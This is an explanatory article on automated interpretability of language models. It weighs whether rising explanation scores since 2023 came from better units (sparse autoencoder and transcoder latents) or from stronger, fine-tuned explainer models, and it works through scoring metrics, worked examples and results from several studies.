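# Whether better units or better explainers raised automated interpretability scores after 2023

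## How units, explainers and scores fit together

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal components of another neural network respond to. To score a description, researchers give a model only that description and have it predict when the component will be active. The closer the predictions are to the recorded activity, the higher the score. The method took its present form in May 2023, when researchers at OpenAI applied it to every neuron of a small language model and found that most of the descriptions predicted very little. Published scores have since risen a good deal.

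The cause of the rise in scores is hard to settle because several things changed over the same years. Many researchers stopped explaining raw neurons and turned to components that a second network had learned to pick out. The models writing the descriptions also grew much stronger, and the tests changed. Separating these influences requires knowing what goes into a score, starting with the thing being explained, called the *unit* from here on. The network that contains it is the *subject model*.

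### Neurons and the units that replaced them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which each layer of the model revises in turn. GPT-2 XL, the subject model of the 2023 work, has 48 layers, each with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 6,400 neurons. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) count 307,200 neurons in total. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get one number per token, called the neuron's activation.

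Some neurons can be described in a short phrase. One neuron in GPT-2 XL is active on the word "together", but only after "get"; *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists it among several such finds from the OpenAI study. Most neurons, however, are *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase covers them. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes as a model representing more concepts than its activation vector has dimensions. Concepts then have to share neurons. This works because only a few concepts are present in any one passage, so those that share a neuron rarely appear together.

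If concepts lie along directions that cut across many neurons, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do so. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into m numbers, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), for i = 1, …, m

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each i is one *latent* (many papers call it a feature). The vector wᵢ and the number cᵢ fix when the latent switches on, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂, and b is a shared offset. The number of latents, m, is far larger than the number of dimensions in x. For Google's Gemma 2 9B model, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of about 16,000 and 131,000 latents; in all their SAEs fewer than 60 latents are active at a time. Training produces that sparsity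 by minimising a loss with two parts:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum penalises total activity, and λ sets their relative weight. Without the sum, an SAE this wide could copy its input with thousands of latents on at once, which would be no improvement on the input itself. The decoder directions also need a fixed length, or training could evade the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and stretching every dᵢ. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token, with k typically between 32 and 128 according to Zhang and Wang. Both versions train only for faithful and sparse reconstruction, so whether the latents are easier for people or models to describe has to be tested separately.

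A transcoder has the same form and a different target. Where an SAE reproduces its own input, a transcoder takes the vector x that enters an MLP block and learns to reproduce what comes out of the block:

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x), with ŷ = b′ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

A transcoder's latents substitute for a layer's computation, while an SAE's latents decompose a state the model has already computed. The same procedure can still explain and score neurons, SAE latents and transcoder latents, because each yields one number per token.

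### From passages to a score

Researchers first run a large body of text through the subject model and record the unit's activation on every token. In the OpenAI study, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used 64-token excerpts from the internet text GPT-2 was trained on. Lee and colleagues, who built on OpenAI's code, put the number of excerpts at 60,000. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens from a public web corpus.

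Next, a language model called the *explainer* sees a selection of passages on which the unit was active and writes a short description of what they have in common. In the OpenAI study, the explainer was GPT-4, and it saw the five excerpts with the highest activations, each formatted as a column of tokens beside a column of numbers. (The course notes *Automated Interpretability*, by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), give different figures: 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) Paulo and colleagues instead gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens set between delimiters and their strengths listed after the passage. When they showed only the strongest examples, the descriptions were specific but missed the unit's weaker activity. Sampling the whole range produced descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too vague to mean much.

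A third model, the *scorer*, then receives the description and some other passages, without the activations, and makes predictions about those activations. The explanation score is any number that measures how well the predictions match the recorded activations. Most published results use one of three such scores.

*Simulation* is the oldest of them and comes from the OpenAI study, where the scorer goes by the name of simulator. It predicts an activation for every token, and the simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted activations p and true activations a across the tokens t:

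r = Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values. Uninformed guessing scores 0 on average. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100 passages takes about 105,000 input tokens per unit, even in the method's more efficient form, compared with 17,000 for detection.

*Detection* requires less of the scorer. It reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the unit, without having to identify the token responsible. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages (Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each in their comparisons), random guessing scores 0.5, as does always answering yes. An earlier version of the test, in a July 2024 post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, used 50 active passages and 20 inactive ones, so a scorer that always answered yes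 would be right 71 per cent of the time. The group therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones, which restores the chance score to 0.5.

*Fuzzing* applies the yes-or-no question to individual tokens. Each passage has some of its tokens marked. In some passages the marks are on tokens where the unit was active, in the rest they are on other tokens, and the scorer judges which passages are marked correctly. Chance is again 0.5 under balanced accuracy. A sparse latent is at zero on nearly every token, so predicting its activations mostly means finding the few tokens where it is not. Accordingly, Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores track simulation scores more closely than their other scores do.

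### One unit, three scores

A hypothetical unit shows how much these numbers can differ. It is active on the word "bank" when the word means the edge of a river, and at zero everywhere else. The explainer saw a few river passages and described the unit as "the word 'bank'", which is too broad. Using that description, the scorer predicts 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 wherever the word appears.

| Passage | True activation on "bank" | Predicted activation on "bank" |
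|---|---|---|
| They moored by the muddy bank | 8 | 10 |
| The steep bank gave way | 6 | 10 |
| The bank raised its rates | 0 | 10 |
| She boiled two eggs | (word absent) | (word absent) |

If each word counts as one token, there are 20 tokens, and 17 of them have a true and a predicted activation of zero. The correlation between true and predicted activations over all 20 is 0.78. For detection, the scorer classifies the first three passages as active and the eggs passage as inactive. This is correct for both active passages and one of the two inactive ones, so the score is 0.75. Fuzzing uses two copies of each river passage, one with "bank" marked and one with a wrong word marked, such as "moored" in one passage and "gave" in the other. Using the description, the scorer classifies all four copies correctly, so the fuzzing score is 1.0.

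So the same description of the same unit scores 0.78, 0.75 or 1.0. Paulo and colleagues note this pattern, in which a description that names the right token but ignores the context does well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

Suppose the unit, the description and the scorer stay the same, but another five-word sentence without "bank" replaces the sentence about interest rates. Detection rises to 1.0 and simulation to 0.99, just short of 1.0 because the scorer fails to tell an 8 from a 6. The description is as wrong as before, but the test no longer contains the case that exposes it. This is a realistic concern because the 2023 test usually did not contain such cases.

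### The scores of 2023

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator and published a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. They relied mostly on scores from a "top-and-random" sample. For each neuron, the simulator worked through ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*). The sample included top excerpts because a neuron is strongly active on so little text that ten random excerpts might show almost none of its behaviour, and a correlation computed on them would be mostly noise. Atkinson and Feucht give polysemanticity as another reason, since even if no simple description fits everything a neuron does, one can still check whether the method works on its strongest activity.

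The drawback is that the random half is a weak check on descriptions that are too broad. Huang and colleagues calculate that if a share q of all passages contains a word that would expose the description's error, the chance of finding at least one such passage among the five is 1 − (1 − q)⁵, or roughly 5q when q is small. If one passage in a thousand mentions the kind of bank that lends money, the test catches the faulty description above about once in 200 tries.

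Even on this lenient sample, scores were poor, averaging 0.15 according to Pichat and colleagues. Atkinson and Feucht give 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10 and add that scores fall with depth. A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variance in a unit's activity. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. It reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which it takes to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the released data. On either figure, these neurons are around half a per cent of the total or less, and OpenAI judged most of them not very interesting.

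Huang and colleagues drew 300 descriptions from those that had scored 0.8 or above and tested them on new sentences. When a sentence contained something that fitted the description, the neuron was active 64 per cent of the time. The descriptions covered half of the cases where the neuron was active. The test was somewhat harsh on the original work, because GPT-3.5 wrote part of the test text and the researchers counted any activation above zero, whereas the original score was a correlation, which gives most of its weight to strong activations. But the audit also found almost no correlation (−0.1) within this group between a description's original simulation score and its result on the new test.

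OpenAI itself had warned that high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation between the input and the neuron's activity and don't describe the neuron's effect on the model's output. The same limit applies to detection and fuzzing.

### What a score depends on

For a given unit u, explainer e and protocol p, one can write the explanation score as

S = S(u, e, p)

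where the protocol takes in everything else: the text corpus, the choice of passages, the prompts, the metric and the scorer. None of the three arguments is a formality. The 2023 study alone found higher scores with stronger explainers, with subject models that used other activation functions and with optimised directions in place of neurons, while people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

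Studies that compare different kinds of unit often compare different subject models too. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores in the OpenAI study dropped steeply as the subject model grew. Comparing neurons in GPT-2 XL with SAE latents in a larger, newer model therefore mixes the effect of the unit with the effect of the model, and may understate how much the latents contribute to the score.

The protocol is easy to overlook because papers tend to describe it in an appendix. When Lee and colleagues reran OpenAI's original prompt on 480 random neurons with GPT-4 as explainer, they got an average score of 0.12. They used a GPT-3.5 model as simulator and did not revise their descriptions, as OpenAI had for some of its own, so either difference could explain the shortfall against OpenAI's 0.15. They also tried a simpler prompt, which showed the plain text followed by a list of the active tokens.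 It raised the average on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as explainer but barely changed it with GPT-4, so the benefit of a better prompt depended on the explainer. In July 2023, two months after publishing its GPT-2 XL results, OpenAI released explanations for the smaller GPT-2 with a notice that slight differences in method made the two sets of results not directly comparable. The notice is preserved in a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

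Subtracting an old score from a new one is meaningless if the metric has changed. For example, a detection score of 0.75 is not 0.60 better than a simulation score of 0.15, because chance is 0.5 for detection and 0 for simulation.

Suppose, though, that the protocol does stay fixed. Write u₀ and e₀ for the neurons and the explainer of 2023, and u₁ and e₁ for their successors. Then the total gain splits into three parts:

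unit effect = S(u₁, e₀) − S(u₀, e₀)

explainer effect = S(u₀, e₁) − S(u₀, e₀)

interaction = S(u₁, e₁) − S(u₁, e₀) − S(u₀, e₁) + S(u₀, e₀)

The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when the units and the explainer both change. It would be positive if, for instance, a strong explainer could pick up subtle patterns in sparse latents but had no single pattern to find in a polysemantic neuron. Suppose, with invented figures, that neurons score 0.15 with the old explainer and latents score 0.55 with the new one. If latents score 0.35 with the old explainer and neurons score 0.20 with the new one, the gain of 0.40 divides into 0.20 for the units, 0.05 for the explainer and 0.15 for the interaction. If those two middle scores were swapped, the units would account for 0.05 and the explainer for 0.20, but the starting and final scores would be the same. A 2023 paper on neurons and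 a 2025 paper on latents provide, at best, the 0.15 and the 0.55. The middle scores have to come from experiments that pair old units with new explainers and new units with old ones.

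## The case that better units produced the gain

One explanation for the rise is that the units improved. Even an excellent explainer cannot write a short, accurate description of a polysemantic neuron, because none exists, whereas almost any competent model can write one for a unit that responds to one thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic made this case early, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They regard the neuron as the wrong unit for people to study, and finding better components as the first step in understanding a network.

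A simple case shows how much a mixture of topics can cost. Suppose that a neuron is at 1 on tokens from k unrelated topics and at 0 elsewhere, and that each topic accounts for a share p of all tokens. The description names one of the topics, and the scorer applies it perfectly. Then the covariance of prediction and truth is p(1 − kp), their variances are p(1 − p) and kp(1 − kp), and the simulation score is

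r = √[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))]

which is close to 1/√k when the topics are rare. With four topics the score is about 0.5, however clearly the explainer writes. A description that listed all four would score 1, but explainers usually write a short phrase.

The limit is looser on OpenAI's top-and-random sample. If a neuron's strongest excerpts are all Korean and the random ones contain none of the neuron's topics, "Korean text" will score close to 1 even though the neuron is polysemantic. A low score on that sample can therefore mean that even the strongest excerpts are a mixture, or that GPT-4 missed a pattern they share. Telling these apart requires changing the unit while keeping the same explainer, as several groups have done. Because each comparison used a single explainer, the results help show whether using neurons lowered scores, but not whether a weak model could have described the new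 units just as well.

### Directions fitted to the score

The largest difference comes from the OpenAI study. Besides neurons, Bills and colleagues explained directions in the activations of layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Like a neuron, a direction v gives one number per token, the dot product v · x with the activation vector x. To find directions with good descriptions, they alternated between two steps, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. They began with a random direction, had the explainer describe it, and had the simulator turn the description into predicted activations p. Then they held p fixed and adjusted v to raise the correlation between v · x and p, using the gradient of the correlation, which is a smooth function of v. The new direction was most active on somewhat different text, so the explainer wrote a new description and the cycle repeated.

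The directions this search found had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same model and layer. The directions' average was higher than the scores of about 98.5 per cent of those neurons.

But the search chose these directions for their high scores. For fixed predictions, the best v is the one that a linear regression of p on x would give. The search therefore succeeds whenever some easily described property can be computed linearly from the layer's activations, even if the model doesn't use that direction. It also favours the properties that are easiest to describe, which may explain little of what the layer does. For these reasons, 0.57 is a generous estimate of the unit effect.

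The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that neurons' low scores did not come from a general inability of models to write descriptions or turn them into predictions. Models available in early 2023 could describe and simulate a unit with a score of about 0.7 when the unit suited them. Many neurons may still follow patterns that are harder to describe, which GPT-4 missed and a better explainer would catch.

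### Sparser neurons

Bills and colleagues also changed the neurons by training subject models with other activation functions, including a sparse one that leaves most neurons at zero on most tokens. Explanation scores improved. Pichat and colleagues also list sparsity among the conditions that raised scores in the OpenAI data. Comparing these models is less clean than the comparison within layer 10, because each activation function required training a different subject model.

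Bricken and colleagues tried to make every neuron in a model stand for one thing by training for sparser activation. Even in models where only one neuron was active at a time, they found that neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain this with a toy case in which text falls into four equally common types, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to choose between three equally likely tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two equally likely tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two types.

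Researchers look for better units with a second network, such as an SAE, after the subject model has finished training. One reason is that an SAE does not have to predict the next token, so the pressure to mix types need not apply to it.

### Latents against other directions

SAEs also aren't trained on explanation scores, so the objection to OpenAI's fitted directions does not apply to their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and scored the latents with OpenAI's top-and-random procedure, using GPT-4 as explainer and GPT-3.5 as simulator. They scored four other sets of directions the same way: the coordinates of the activation vector, random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and independent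 components (directions whose activity looks least like a bell curve).

In a comparison of 150 units of each kind, the latents scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the independent components, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. The explainer was still GPT-4, so the latents' advantage appeared before explainers had improved.

The scores were modest. The first five latents of layer 1, in an arbitrary order, averaged 0.31. "The letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, the number 5 scored 0.57, parts of personal names scored 0.33, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Cunningham and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the advantage fades in later layers. SAEs may work less well there, or the latents may be more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the model's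 output, which GPT-4 did not see. They add that GPT-4 sometimes struggled with patterns that depend on the next or previous token. If those weaknesses lowered the scores in later layers, then the explainer limits the scores of latents too, and a purely unit-based account is too simple.

Several checks support the early-layer result. When Cunningham and colleagues scored on random excerpts alone, all scores fell, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. Latents also have an advantage over plain directions because they activate only above a threshold. To account for this, the researchers restricted the principal and independent components in a similar way, letting only as many be active at once as there were active latents. This explained at most a small fraction of the gap. They also found that SAEs with fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions scored about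 as well as larger ones. The gain thus seems to come from which directions the SAE picks, and it does not require very many of them. Larger SAEs do reconstruct more of the model's activity with latents of similar quality.

These comparisons do not include neurons. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. There is little reason to expect that vector's individual coordinates to mean anything, and the team found them no easier to explain than random directions. Outscoring them is a weaker test than outscoring MLP neurons, because an activation function acts on each neuron separately.

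*Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a 2023 LessWrong post on an earlier stage of the project, compares SAE latents with neurons. In layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the latents of a 2,048-latent SAE scored higher than the layer's 2,048 neurons on samples of 40 to 150 units. Apart from roughly the first 30 principal components, neither principal nor independent components scored higher than neurons. The post also tests a latent's direction separately from its threshold. On the top-and-random sample, latents without their thresholds still beat neurons, and adding a threshold to random directions made no noticeable difference. On random excerpts alone, however, latents without thresholds were almost useless, so both the direction and the threshold contribute.

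In layer 2 of the residual stream, the post's top-and-random score hid an advantage of the latents. They beat the plain coordinates on the strongest excerpts and on the random ones, but not on the two sets combined. This happened because some coordinates stay high throughout an excerpt, for instance in a passage full of numbers. If such a coordinate alternates between 4 and 6 on every token of the top excerpts and stays at 0 in the random ones, and the simulator predicts a constant 5 for the top excerpts and 0 for the random ones, the correlation over all the tokens is 0.96, even though the description explains nothing about the variation within any excerpt.

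The procedure also favours the latents by leaving out those that are rarely active. Cunningham and colleagues skipped any unit that varied in fewer than 20 of their 50,000 excerpts, which removed many latents in MLP layers. In an SAE with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to explain. The average score therefore covers only the latents that passed the filter, not everything the SAE learned. They still found many latents that were easier to explain than neurons, but called the results for MLP layers mixed.

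### A human rater and Claude

Bricken and colleagues compared latents directly with MLP neurons. Their subject model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and the SAE they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. They set aside 168 latents that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million, together about 11 per cent of the total.

For some latents, a short program could replace both explainer and scorer. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent is active. The program uses a string's characters to estimate whether it is Arabic, and its estimates have a correlation of 0.74 with the latent's activity over 40 million tokens. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Bricken and colleagues used similar programs for latents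 that respond to DNA sequences (a correlation of 0.80), Hebrew (0.55) and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters (0.38).

They chose these four latents for being easy to analyse, so the results don't show how a typical latent would score. But the lower scores complicate the claim that a unit with one meaning is easy to describe, because a description can name the right topic and still miss how the SAE splits that topic between latents. The Hebrew latent scored 0.55 partly because a second latent handled some of the pieces into which the model splits Hebrew characters. The base64 rule was too broad because it also matched hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent.

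For a more general comparison, one of the paper's authors rated latents and neurons without being told which was which. He looked at passages from across each unit's range of activation, because polysemantic neurons often seem to have one meaning when a person sees only the strongest examples. He used a scale from 0 to 14 that combined his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the unit made more likely. He rated 412 ranges of activation in 162 units. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which means that he could not form any hypothesis about that neuron.

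No language model took part in this test, so a better explainer cannot have produced the difference. But the only rater belonged to the team, and he may have been able to tell latents from neurons despite the blinding, because on average 88 per cent of a latent's activations in random text were zero, against 54 per cent of a neuron's. Still, that hint seems unlikely to have raised the median from 0 to 12.

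The automated test used Claude 2, Anthropic's language model at the time, as both explainer and scorer. Claude wrote each description from 49 examples: strong, weak and random ones, plus ten in which the tokens that most activated the unit appeared in other contexts. It then predicted activations for 60 new passages of nine tokens each, 20 of which contained these tokens out of context. Those 20 could show that a description such as "the word 'bank'" was too broad. Bricken and colleagues scored the predictions with a Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of values, and got almost the same results with a Pearson correlation. Claude scored significantly higher on latents than on neurons.

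Keeping the explainer fixed did not make the test perfectly even. Claude's instructions included eight human-written worked examples of "features", the paper's word for latents, so the prompt may have prepared Claude for latents but not for the other kind of unit.

The choice of passages mattered more. Bricken and colleagues also weighted the passages by how common each kind is in ordinary text. Many latents dropped to scores very close to zero, while neurons lost relatively little. Latents are typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so nearly all the weight falls on random passages where the latent is inactive, and wrongly predicting activity on a few of them is enough to ruin the correlation. A neuron is active on much more of the random text, so the scorer has some activity to predict. The latents' lead on the automated test therefore depends on a sample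 that contains far more of their activity than ordinary text does.

A further test measured how well descriptions predicted a unit's effect on the model's output. Claude read the description it had written earlier and judged whether the unit should make a given token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were ones that the unit strongly favoured and half were random. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on their effect on the output, so this result is hard to attribute to how the SAE was fitted. It is stronger evidence about the units than the activation scores alone, particularly because latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median activation score than those from the real model but were at chance on the output test.

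### Transcoders

The studies of 2023 replaced neurons with SAE latents. Later work has replaced SAE latents in turn. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with transcoders trained on the same model and data, using Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer throughout. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term to the transcoder's output:

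ŷ = b′ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + Wx

The matrix W computes the part of the MLP block's output that a linear function can reproduce, so the latents can specialise in the rest.

The explainer received passages from across each latent's range of activation, and the scorer then judged 50 active and 50 inactive passages. Detection and fuzzing scores are averages over 500 latents. Simulation scores cover only 50 latents, so they are less certain. They also come only from active passages, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15. In the table, k is the number of latents active on each token.

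| Subject model | k | Detection: SAE | Detection: skip transcoder | Fuzzing: SAE | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Simulation: SAE | Simulation: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 0.702 | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.864 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.672 | 0.811 | 0.718 | 0.869 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 0.727 | 0.838 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 0.717 | 0.794 | 0.772 | 0.857 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
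| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 0.758 | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Skip transcoders scored higher in every row and on every measure. Ordinary transcoders came close, with 0.787 for detection and 0.854 for fuzzing at k = 32, though the researchers scored them only on Pythia 160M. The descriptions of transcoder latents also held up better on weak activations and produced fewer false alarms. This fits the idea that each latent stands for one thing across its whole range, the property Bricken and colleagues found lacking in neurons.

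The advantage in detection ranges from 0.14 on Pythia 160M with k = 64 down to 0.04 on Gemma 2 2B. The two largest models have the smallest advantages, but they also differ from the Pythia models in architecture and training data, so model size may not be the reason.

Units that are easier to describe would be less useful if they captured less of what the model does. To check this, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose replaced the MLP block's real output with each sparse network's output and measured how much worse the subject model became at predicting text. Skip transcoders did less damage than SAEs in every case. On Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose by 0.53 per cent with the skip transcoder and 1.6 per cent with the SAE. Ordinary transcoders scored better than SAEs on interpretability but did not have this advantage. On Pythia 160M with k = 64, they raised the loss by 1.46 per cent, compared with 0.79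 per cent for the SAE.

Since the explainer and the protocol stayed the same, the gap between the two kinds of latent is strictly a unit effect, as is the advantage of SAE latents over neurons that EleutherAI found with its own scoring pipeline. It is less clear which property of the transcoder is responsible. The SAEs in this comparison read the MLP block's output, after the block has transformed its input. The transcoders read the input itself, which may be easier to relate to the text. The comparison did not include SAEs trained on the residual stream, so the table does not show how transcoders score against them.

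## The case that better explainers produced the gain

Another explanation is that the neurons studied in 2023 were easier to describe than their scores suggested, but GPT-4 described them badly. OpenAI leaned toward this view when it published the work. It expected more intelligent models to write better explanations, and it had found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. The audit by Huang and colleagues also suggests that the descriptions were weak, since it found frequent errors even in the highest-scoring ones. People who hold this view can accept that many neurons are polysemantic and still claim that the same neurons would score higher with an explainer that was larger, better prompted, trained for the task or able to run experiments.

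This view has a logical advantage because each score measures one description of a unit, so it sets only a lower limit on how well anyone could describe that unit. If a second description of the same neuron scores higher, the first score was not the best possible, but failing to find a better description leaves the best possible score unknown.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce report five descriptions of one neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, all written by GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap relative of GPT-4. The descriptions scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst mentioned "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A researcher who had asked for only one description would probably have concluded that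 the neuron made no sense. One example cannot show how common such neurons are. That requires average scores from experiments that change the explainer and keep the neurons the same.

### Larger models, revisions and prompts

Bills and colleagues ran the first such experiments. They had explainers of different sizes describe the same subject model's neurons, and scores rose with the explainer's size, though only slowly, as Atkinson and Feucht summarise the result. (EleutherAI later varied the explainer's size as well, but on sparse latents.)

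They also had GPT-4 revise its descriptions. After writing one, GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples. The researchers ran these through the subject model, and GPT-4 rewrote the description using the resulting activations. In the earlier "bank" example, GPT-4 might generate a sentence about interest rates and, if the unit stayed at zero, add that the word has to refer to a river. Leo Gao, one of the authors, had noticed early on that many descriptions were too broad. Revision addressed this problem and raised scores.

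The top-and-random sample probably understates the benefit, because it rarely reveals when a description is too broad. A correction can make the description much better while barely changing its score.

The simpler prompt from Lee and colleagues changed only how the evidence was presented to the explainer. It averaged 959 tokens per neuron, compared with 2,338 for OpenAI's prompt. They tested both prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on random neurons and on neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. Five of the authors also rated descriptions of neurons from the second group on a 1-to-5 scale, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

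| Explainer | Prompt | Score, random neurons | Score, preselected neurons | Human rating, preselected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | Simpler | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4 | Simpler | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 |

With OpenAI's prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.025 higher than GPT-3.5 on random neurons. The lead disappeared with the simpler prompt, so part of GPT-4's apparent advantage was its ability to cope with an awkward format. On the preselected neurons, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4. The two models did not explain exactly the same neurons (Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 twice as many), but the standard errors are at most 0.006, too small for chance to explain that gap.

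These effects are small. Every score on random neurons lies between 0.09 and 0.13, and neither the better prompt nor switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 adds more than about 0.03. With OpenAI's prompt, however, human raters scored GPT-4's descriptions almost a full point higher than GPT-3.5's, even though their simulation scores were slightly lower. Either the raters rewarded good writing that has little to do with the neuron, or the simulator failed to use real improvements. Supporters of the explainer view would favour the second reading, but these data don't show which is right.

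Lee and colleagues also used 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI's researchers designed to have a known correct description. Since every puzzle can be described correctly, any failure must come from the explainer or its prompt. GPT-4's answers were closer to the correct ones than GPT-3.5's, with an average similarity of 0.856 against 0.842 under OpenAI's prompt. The simpler prompt helped both models a little. With so few puzzles, the differences are borderline statistically significant.

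### Training an explainer on its best descriptions

Larger gains came from training the explainer for the task. Transluce built its research programme around this idea. In their introductory letter, the founders proposed training agents on the vast amount of data available inside a model, which they said would put the field "on the right side of the bitter lesson". The bitter lesson is computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight.

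Choi and colleagues studied the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran the model on a large collection of chat conversations and web text, which they divided into three parts. They used the first part to find the passages on which each neuron was most active. Neurons in this model can also take negative values, so the team separately collected the passages where each neuron's value was most negative and gave them their own descriptions.

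GPT-4o-mini then read 10 to 20 of a neuron's passages, with the most active tokens marked by delimiters, and wrote a description. It did this 50 times per neuron, and the choice of passages and the worked example in the prompt varied between attempts. A simulator scored all 50 descriptions on passages from the second part of the text: the 20 on which the neuron was most active and 5 random ones. The researchers kept the description with the highest correlation. After repeating this for 2,000 neurons, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the selected description when shown a neuron's passages.

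The simulation score therefore filters the training data. Training makes the explainer more likely to write the kind of description that has predicted activity well on other neurons, rather than correcting individual descriptions. For example, the explainer may list word fragments instead of making a vague remark about technical terms.

Choi and colleagues measured how this compares with simply asking an untrained model more often. The average score of the best of k descriptions followed a power law, which has the form

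s(k) ≈ a − b · k^(−c)

Here a is the score that the explainer would approach with unlimited attempts, and b and c determine how fast it gets there. The score rises quickly over the first few attempts and slowly after that. The untrained GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 attempts to match the trained version's score at 50. Training also raised a, the apparent limit, for the same set of neurons, so the explainer was at least partly responsible for the earlier limit.

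The researchers then used the trained model's best descriptions of 8,000 neurons to train a second explainer from Llama 3.1 8B. It scored slightly higher than the first trained model and clearly higher than prompted GPT-4o-mini. They did not compare it with the full GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step lowered scores, as did adding more worked examples, though both methods often improve a model's answers. Choi and colleagues suspect that both made the descriptions less varied, which would leave less to choose from.

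For the published database, the trained GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 descriptions for each direction of all 458,752 neurons, and the simulator picked the best. On 100 random neurons, these descriptions averaged 0.61 on the third part of the text, which was not used to choose them, compared with 0.55 for an expert's descriptions. In most layers, the most common score in this database is around 0.5 or above, whereas in OpenAI's data it is near 0. Scores in some layers form two separate peaks, as one might expect if only some neurons follow a describable pattern.

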